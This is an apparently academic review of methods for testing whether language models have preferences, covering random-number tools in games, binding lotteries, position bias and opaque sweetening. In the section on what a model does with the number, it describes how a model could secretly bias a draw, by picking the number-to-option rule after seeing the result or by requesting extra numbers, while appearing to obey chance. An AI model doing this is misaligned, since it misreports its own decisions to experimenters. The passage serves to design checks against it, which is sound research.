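All six models used the tool almost every time in the basic version, but they diverged once Row's prize went up. Claude Haiku kept using it and came close to equilibrium. Gemma mostly stopped, using it in 7% of its decisions across the two versions with a raised prize, and having the tool did not improve its play. Nemotron kept using it, but as Column it chose Left about 31% of the time with the highest prize, when equilibrium requires 12.5%, apparently because it turned the tool's random numbers into choices with the wrong odds.

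Foster also estimated how much an opponent could gain by learning the patterns in half of each model's replies and playing against the other half. With the tool available, an opponent facing Gemma, Gemini, Qwen or Nemotron could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. The gains against Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna were too small to distinguish from zero.

### Could tool use reveal a preference?

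Gemma's behaviour as Row looks like a preference test with a clear result. If Gemma expects Column to play each side half the time, Top and Bottom are both worth $150 on average in the basic version, where Gemma draws a number. With the prize doubled, Top is worth $250 and Bottom still $150, and Gemma takes Top without drawing. An experimenter might therefore offer the tool alongside the two job offers, without mentioning randomizing, and treat a request for a number as a sign that the model has no preference.

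This has an advantage over listing "flip a coin" as an answer because the tool isn't among the options, so a habit of choosing the third option or the most cautious-sounding one can't lead the model to request it. It also shows what the model does before it commits to an answer. But the game results give several reasons for doubt.

Gemma's requests as Column fell from 98% in the basic version to 17% and then 3%, even though Column's own prizes were the same in every version. In the sampled replies that chose Right, Gemma predicted that the larger prize would draw Row to Top, which made Right the better choice. In those that chose Left, it concluded that either action would earn it $100 and broke the tie by looking at what the two players would earn together. Foster picked equal numbers of each kind from the version without the tool, so these replies don't show how common each argument was.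 They do show that a model can find two options equal for itself and still choose between them without randomizing.

Claude Haiku requested a random number in 99% of its game decisions, regardless of the prizes. Its tool use therefore suggests that it almost never had a preference, although without the tool it strongly favored Top whenever Row's prize was higher. Perhaps it would have mixed without the tool if it could, or perhaps it uses any tool that seems to suit the task. Foster never offered an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator, which would have helped show how much of the use was habit. He notes that his comparison also includes the effect of the paragraph describing the tool, because mentioning random numbers may suggest that randomizing is appropriate.

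A game also gives a player a reason to be unpredictable, since an opponent can exploit habits, but a woman choosing between a law firm and an orchestra has no opponent. Models that use a random number generator in matching pennies may not use one to choose between jobs, so we can't infer their rate of tool use in one setting from their rate in the other.

Even if these problems disappeared, a request for a random number would not distinguish indifference from incomparability, since either can lead an agent to let chance decide. If a model doesn't request one, that is also only weak evidence of a preference, because an undecided model may take the first-listed job, as models without the tool took the first-listed option in the basic game.

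Improving one of the jobs in small steps might distinguish indifference from incomparability. The versions of the game can't do this because their smallest change doubled the prize, which would be enough to settle the choice for an indifferent agent and for many agents with incomparable options. Gemini's gradual decline from 100% to 38% could reflect a wide range of incomparability, or differences between conversations in what Gemini expected its opponent to do.

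### What the model does with the number

The tool repairs the draw, but the model still decides whether to request a number and what to do with it. Foster's prompt stated that the model's final answer, not the tool's result, is its decision.

When the prompt stated the odds, the models followed the random numbers closely. The obvious rule is to choose the named letter if the number is below its stated probability. The three commercial models' answers fitted this rule in 1,066 to 1,076 of 1,080 decisions each. Nearly all the exceptions, across all six models, fitted the reverse rule, which gives the named letter the high numbers and is equally fair. Only 8 decisions, all by Qwen, fitted neither. The models also chose the less likely letter about as often as they should have; Gemma, for example, chose it 663 times, against an expected 666.

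This check doesn't work at even odds, which a preference test would normally use. Suppose the tool returns 0.31. The model takes the firm if numbers below 0.5 stand for the firm, and the orchestra if they stand for the orchestra. Either rule is fair if the model settles on it before seeing the number, but a model that chooses the rule afterwards can take whichever job it likes and still appear to have obeyed. Gemma used the mirror-image rule in 201 of 480 decisions at even odds, but in only 31 of 3,840 at other odds. It may have given the low numbers to whichever letter came first in the prompt or the alphabet. Its overall split was 48.5%, so there is no sign that it was cheating, but it also had no reason to care which letter it chose.

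An experimenter can close this gap by writing the rule into the prompt, for example "below 0.5 means the firm", and recording the numbers. The experimenter can then see which answers break the rule.

A model could also bias the draw by requesting more than one number. Foster allowed up to four per decision. If a model requested another each time the number pointed to the orchestra, it would end up with the firm in 15 of 16 cases, or about 94%, even though every number was fair. In Foster's data, Qwen requested more than one number in 30 decisions and Nemotron in 17, out of nearly 13,000 each, and the other four models never did. Limiting each decision to one number would prevent this bias.

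Both changes let the experimenter check whether the model followed the draw, but neither forces it to. A model that draws 0.31 when the rule assigns that number to the firm can still answer "the orchestra", unless the experimenter carries out the result without asking it again.

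## Can a lottery run by the experimenter repair the test?

The experimenter can also make the random draw instead of asking the model to. In a binding lottery, the model chooses from three options: "the law firm", "the orchestra", and "the firm or the orchestra with even odds, drawn by us". If it chooses the third, the experimenter draws a random number and carries out the result without consulting the model again.

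A lottery run by the experimenter removes the failures that arise when a model makes a draw or uses one. The model never produces a random number, so a tendency to output "heads" or "42" can't affect the result. It also can't request a second number, decide what a number stands for after seeing it, or give an answer that contradicts the draw, as it could with a random number tool. A preference also can't influence a pick that the model calls random. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of tests for social bias, found that models told to "provide a random answer" still had strong preferences. Such a model might pick the male candidate whether he is option A or option B. If it chooses a binding lottery instead, both candidates have the same chance.

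The model still has to choose the lottery, and that choice can depend on things other than how it ranks the two jobs, such as a preference for treating people equally or a habit of giving neutral answers. That habit varies between models. In *Mind the Gap*, Gemma 3 4B answered "equal preference" about 70% of the time, while Llama models mostly picked a side. A model with Gemma's habit would probably choose lotteries often, whatever the options.

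A model may also doubt that the draw will have real consequences and treat the question as hypothetical. People in a laboratory can watch the draw and leave with the prize, but a model only reads that a draw will take place.

### Position, wording and the third line

The order and wording of the menu matter too. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected yearly return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning. In some menus, both letters stood for the same portfolio, so an unbiased model would give each letter a 50% probability. The scores imply that, on average, Qwen 3 14B gave its favoured letter 99.95%, GPT-4o 99.5% and Llama 3.1 8B 58%.

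Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias has no economic consequence because either letter leads to the same portfolio, but their appendix shows that position also affects choices between different portfolios. They showed seven open-weight models each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, this never happened in 1,260 comparisons. It happened in 14% of comparisons when a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive.

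Position therefore matters most near a tie, which is where an experimenter uses sweetening. Across a large set of menus, being listed first added an average of 1.38 to an option's logit for Qwen 3 14B, while an extra percentage point of return added about 0.6. If two portfolios are exactly tied and the experimenter improves one by a percentage point, the model would choose the improved portfolio about 88% of the time when it comes first and 31% when it comes second. An experimenter might read this as a failed sweetening and conclude that the portfolios are incomparable, even though the model has a complete ranking and a bias toward the first option.

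Buchanan and Foster remove the bonus by averaging the log odds over the two orders, which leaves the 0.6. This works best with open-weight models, because their logits can be read directly. The bonus varies between menus, so an average from one set of options may not apply to another.

Adding a third option can change the odds between the first two. When Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both others, the odds between the original two shifted in every model. Gemma 4 31B's score corresponds to a shift by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's to about 1.2. A lottery might have a similar effect, so an experimenter should also offer the lottery against each job separately.

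Rewording the question also changed the models' apparent tastes. Llama 3.1 8B was clearly risk-averse in the main version but almost risk-neutral when the same portfolios appeared in a compact layout. Asking four models to reason before answering increased the position effect in all four and reversed its direction in one.

### A full protocol

A protocol for models could combine the binding lottery with sweetening. As controls, it would ask each question in a fresh conversation and present the options in every order and in several wordings.

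1. **Direct choice.** The model chooses between A and B, with no lottery on the menu.
2. **Sweetening.** The experimenter improves A slightly and asks again, then restores A and improves B. The improvement has to make the option better in every respect, and there is still no lottery.
3. **Free lottery.** The menu now includes "A or B with even odds, drawn by us".
4. **Rising fee.** The experimenter lowers both prizes in the lottery by a small amount, then by larger amounts.
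5. **Identical options.** The same option appears twice, alongside a lottery between the two copies at a small fee.
6. **One option plainly worse.** The model chooses between A and a slightly worse version of A.
7. **Nobody to treat equally.** The experimenter repeats the lottery steps with options that affect no one else.

The control with a plainly worse option also checks whether the improvement is large enough. If a model doesn't reliably choose the firm with $500 more over the firm without it, $500 is too small to give an interpretable result in the sweetening step.

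Testing one pair of options takes 38 prompts: 2 for the direct choice in both orders, 12 for three sizes of improvement to either option in both orders, and 24 for a lottery at four prices in all six orders. With three wordings of each prompt and 20 conversations per wording, that comes to 2,280 calls before any controls.

Studies of how models divide money show why the last control is needed. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits, but that masking the social context moved them towards taking the larger payoff. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same contrast to estimate motives. Its menus award experimental currency to the model and a non-profit, and some also award it to a passive recipient. Its formula for an option's value includes altruism and a dislike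 of unequal payoffs only when there is a recipient.

### What each kind of subject should do

The table shows what five kinds of subject should choose. The indifferent subject, the hedging subject and the subject with a fairness rule all rank A and B exactly equal. The indifferent subject maximizes expected utility, the hedging subject prefers a mixture to either option, and the subject with a fairness rule wants the people affected to have equal chances. To allow for the fairness rule, A and B benefit different people in the first four rows. The last subject always chooses the option with a particular position, label or phrase.

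| Step | Indifferent | Incomparable | Hedging | Fairness rule | Position or wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, both orders | Either | Either | Either | Either | Same position or label |
| A or B, one slightly improved | Improved option | Either | Improved option | Improved option | Same position or label |
| Free lottery | Any of the three | Any of the three | Lottery | Lottery | Depends on position and wording |
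| Lottery at a small fee | A or B | Any of the three | Lottery | Lottery | Ignores the fee |
| Identical options, lottery at a fee | Not the lottery | Not the lottery | Not the lottery | Not the lottery | Ignores the fee |
| One option plainly worse | Better option | Better option | Better option | Better option | May take the worse option |
| Lottery at a small fee, nobody else affected | A or B | Any of the three | Lottery | A or B | Ignores the fee |

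The fee separates hedging from indifference, because an indifferent subject gains nothing from the lottery and has no reason to pay for it. Removing the other people separates hedging from fairness, because a hedger will still pay and a subject following a fairness rule will not. Including a plainly worse option reveals a subject that chooses by position regardless of content.

Sweetening separates the incomparable subject from the indifferent and hedging subjects, but only if the incomparable subject rejects an improved option. The clearest result would be a subject choosing B over the improved A and A over the improved B. No single complete ranking allows this, because B would have to be at least as good as the improved A, and therefore better than A, while A would likewise have to be better than B.

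Private coin tosses weaken this test for people, but they should matter less for models because many models can't make a fair draw in their own text.

The protocol still cannot distinguish some pairs of subjects. An incomparable subject may take the improved option each time and refuse every fee, as the indifferent subject does, or take the improved option and pay for the lottery, as the hedger does. The incomparable column has "either" or "any" in five of the seven rows, so the protocol can rule out the other four subjects but can hardly ever rule out incomparability.

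A model that favors the first option only when the options are nearly tied creates another confound. It passes the test with the plainly worse option, since position had no effect on any of those choices in Buchanan and Foster's data. In the sweetening step, though, its preference for the first option may outweigh the improvement. The experimenter can detect this by checking whether reversing the order changes which option the model rejects.

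The table also leaves out a model whose ranking changes from one conversation to the next, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* suggests some do. Its answers in the sweetening step can look like incomparability, but it prefers one of the jobs in each conversation, so it should refuse even a free lottery if it maximizes expected utility. Rejecting improvements and also taking the free lottery is therefore better evidence of incomparability than rejecting improvements alone. Refusing the lottery doesn't rule out incomparability, because a subject that can't compare the jobs doesn't have to take it.

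### Opaque sweetening

The experimenter could also sweeten the lottery itself. Suppose a coin flip determines whether the subject gets the firm or the orchestra, and the subject chooses between two ways of assigning the prizes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | Firm | Orchestra |
| Sweetened lottery | Orchestra with $500 more | Firm with $500 more |

An indifferent subject prefers the sweetened lottery because its prize is better however the coin lands. A subject who can't rank the jobs, even when one pays $500 more, doesn't have this reason. If the coin lands heads, she is choosing between the firm and the orchestra with $500 more, and if it lands tails, between the orchestra and the firm with $500 more. She has no preference in either case, so she knows in advance that she won't prefer the sweetened lottery's prize to the plain one's. Yet the sweetened lottery offers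 the same two jobs at the same odds, each with a higher salary.

The puzzle, which philosophers call opaque sweetening, comes from Hare's *Take the sugar*. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) describes it as a conflict between two principles. One is stochastic dominance, which compares how likely each lottery is to give something at least as good as each possible prize. Both lotteries give a 50% chance of something at least as good as the plain firm job. The sweetened lottery also gives a 50% chance of something at least as good as the firm job with $500 more, and the plain lottery gives none. The same holds for the orchestra, so stochastic dominance requires the subject to prefer the sweetened lottery.

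The other principle, statewise maximality, compares the prizes for each way the coin can land. It permits a subject to lack a preference for the sweetened lottery if, however the coin lands, she may lack a preference for the sweetened prize. Miriam Schoenfield has defended a version of it, as have Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield.

One argument for statewise maximality is that the subject won't prefer the sweetened prize once she knows how the coin landed, so she may defer to her better-informed self. Francis and Gustafsson answer with a simpler case, in which one gamble gives the firm with a bonus on heads and without it on tails, and another does the reverse. The subject knows that she will prefer one gamble's result to the other's once the coin lands, but she should be indifferent between the gambles now. So she can't always adopt now the attitude that she will have later.

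Another argument is that lotteries matter only for the prizes they lead to, and the sweetened lottery never leads to a prize she prefers to the plain lottery's. Francis and Gustafsson reply that she still has reasons for and against each prize, even if those reasons don't give her a preference. In their example, she could have a career in law, which pays better, or poetry, which is more fulfilling. Both lotteries offer the same prospect of fulfilment and the sweetened one offers more money, so nothing she cares about favours the plain lottery overall.

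Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for stochastic dominance. Suppose C is worse than both jobs in every respect. If a coin decides between the firm and C, it shouldn't matter which side stands for the firm, and the same is true of the orchestra and C. They prove that it then can't matter which side stands for which job when the coin decides between the firm and the orchestra. The proof assumes that preferences are transitive and that the subject can ignore cases in which two gambles give the same prize. She can therefore swap the prizes in the plain lottery without loss, and after the swap the sweetened lottery is better on both sides of the coin. Someone who accepts statewise maximality would have to reject one of these assumptions.

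If Francis and Gustafsson are right, a rational subject always chooses the sweetened lottery, whether or not she can rank the jobs, so the experimenter learns nothing from her choice. If their opponents are right, a rational subject who finds the jobs incomparable may choose either lottery. Choosing the plain one would then be evidence against indifference, though it might also be a careless answer. Models would probably choose the sweetened lottery whichever side is right, since all 12 of Buchanan and Foster's models recognized when one portfolio was better in both respects, but that choice wouldn't show that their preferences are complete.

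The dispute also affects what a refused fee means. Suppose the subject must pay $100 for the lottery. On heads, she gets the firm minus $100, which is worse than the firm alone. On tails, she gets the orchestra minus $100, which she doesn't prefer to the firm. If she follows a strict rule that compares the prizes case by case, she would refuse to pay. The same reasoning applies if she compares the lottery with the orchestra. A subject with incomparable options who follows this rule never pays, so she looks indifferent in the fee step.

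Francis and Gustafsson reject the strict rule because it can lead a subject to prefer one gamble to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But the weaker principle still allows her to refuse to pay, and the theories of Aumann and Bewley allow her to do either. An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by telling the subject that the odds are even but not which result gives which job. She then can't compare the prizes result by result, though this doesn't settle whether she should pay.

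### Letting people mark several options

An experiment with people shows how a binding draw can work without the word "lottery". In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed subjects 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards worth £20 per pair. Subjects received £2.40 at the start and could mark as many pairs as they liked.

At the end, the computer picked one menu for each subject. A subject who had marked some but not all of its options then chose one. She kept the £2.40 if she had marked that option, but only £1.20 if she hadn't. If she had marked every option, the experimenter used a random number to pick one for her, and she kept the £2.40.

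Marking both options on a two-option menu is therefore the same as choosing a free binding lottery. Subjects did so in 16% of those menus. They marked every option in 6.6% of menus with three options and 3.2% of those with four. Gerasimou excluded three people who had marked every option every time and analysed the other 138. Of these, 98 marked every option at least once. He judged that 100 of the 138 came close to following a ranking that allows ties. For 83 of those 100, the best-fitting ranking included at least one tie.

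Gerasimou assumes that subjects can rank all the options, so he interprets marking every option as indifference. That is reasonable for a subject who fits his assumptions, because marking a worse option risks receiving it. But a subject who can't compare two gift-card pairs may mark both for the same reason as one who finds them equal, and a hedger may mark both because she wants a random draw between them. Subjects who marked more options were less consistent and took longer on average. Gerasimou suggests that some of them may have had no clear preferences.

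On larger menus, the cost of a reversal gives subjects another motive to mark more than one option. A subject who marks two of three options can still choose between them later for free, which she may want if she is undecided or expects to change her mind. On a menu with two options, she can't keep the choice open, because marking both gives her the draw.

A model has no memory of its first answer, so the experimenter would have to include that answer in the later prompt, as Gerasimou did when he reminded his subjects of their marks. The reminder could make the model repeat its answer. Without the reminder, the penalty would depend on a decision that the model has no record of. The design also needs a substitute for the £20 in gift cards and the loss of £1.20.

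### What could replace money and cost?

One possible prize is a donation to one of two charities. The experimenter could promise to pay it after the draw and subtract the fee whichever charity receives it. Models rank such outcomes consistently, but the ranking may have little influence on what they do elsewhere.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a ranking that predicted 94% of its remaining choices. Then they asked the model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. In some prompts the outcome was one the model ranked high, and in others one it ranked low.

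Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to do their best, the judges preferred that work 77% of the time, so the models could improve and the judges could recognize the improvement. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore the stated consequences altogether, because their work got worse when the prompt named a harmful cause.

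This suggests that a model's payment for a lottery is weaker evidence of wanting it than a person's payment with her own money. It doesn't invalidate a fee paid in donations, because the protocol only requires that a model choose a larger donation over a smaller one, and the control with the plainly worse option checks whether it does.

The options could instead be tasks that the model carries out, such as summarizing a contract or writing programme notes for a concert. The experimenter would make the draw and assign the task in the same conversation, so the result would be real and immediate. The fee could be an extra chore, such as proofreading a page. The chore would work as a fee only if the model avoided it when it gained nothing by accepting it. The experimenter could check this by offering a choice between summarizing the contract alone and summarizing it and also proofreading a page.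 If the model chose the extra work, perhaps because it seemed more helpful, the chore would not work as a fee.

An experimenter who asks a model to name the highest fee it would pay may also get inconsistent answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models what a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be willing to pay $10 to swap the second for the first. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' answers. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result doesn't show how a model would value its own options, but it is still a reason to offer the lottery at one fixed fee at a time and record the choice.

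### What experimenters have tried with models

Several studies have given models choices that involve lotteries, but none of those described here used this protocol, and no other published study appears to have done so.

*Utility Engineering* had models compare gambles over outcomes with the outcomes themselves. As models became more capable, the utility fitted to a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This held even when the odds were not stated. For example, the fitted utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances of winning. Such a model would gain little from hedging, since a mixture would be worth no more to it than the average of its outcomes.

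*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests whether reasoning models' preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms of expected utility, including completeness.

Buchanan and Foster came closest to the controls. They included identical options, plainly worse options and counterbalanced orders, and they measured the effect of a third option. But they only described the portfolios and never drew a result. Their menus had no lottery between the two portfolios, no fee and no way to report that the portfolios were hard to compare. They define completeness as the probability that the model answers with one of the listed letters, which could easily be high even if the model found many options incomparable.

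Their last experiment suggests a way to check the protocol before anyone relies on it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk, once nearly neutral and once more cautious, and estimated that attitude from its choices between new portfolios. The estimates were close to the targets, at 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for 0.0045. An experimenter could similarly train one model to break exact ties at random, another to hedge and a third to follow a rule that leaves some options unranked. The protocol would pass if someone who didn't know which model was which could identify them from their choices.
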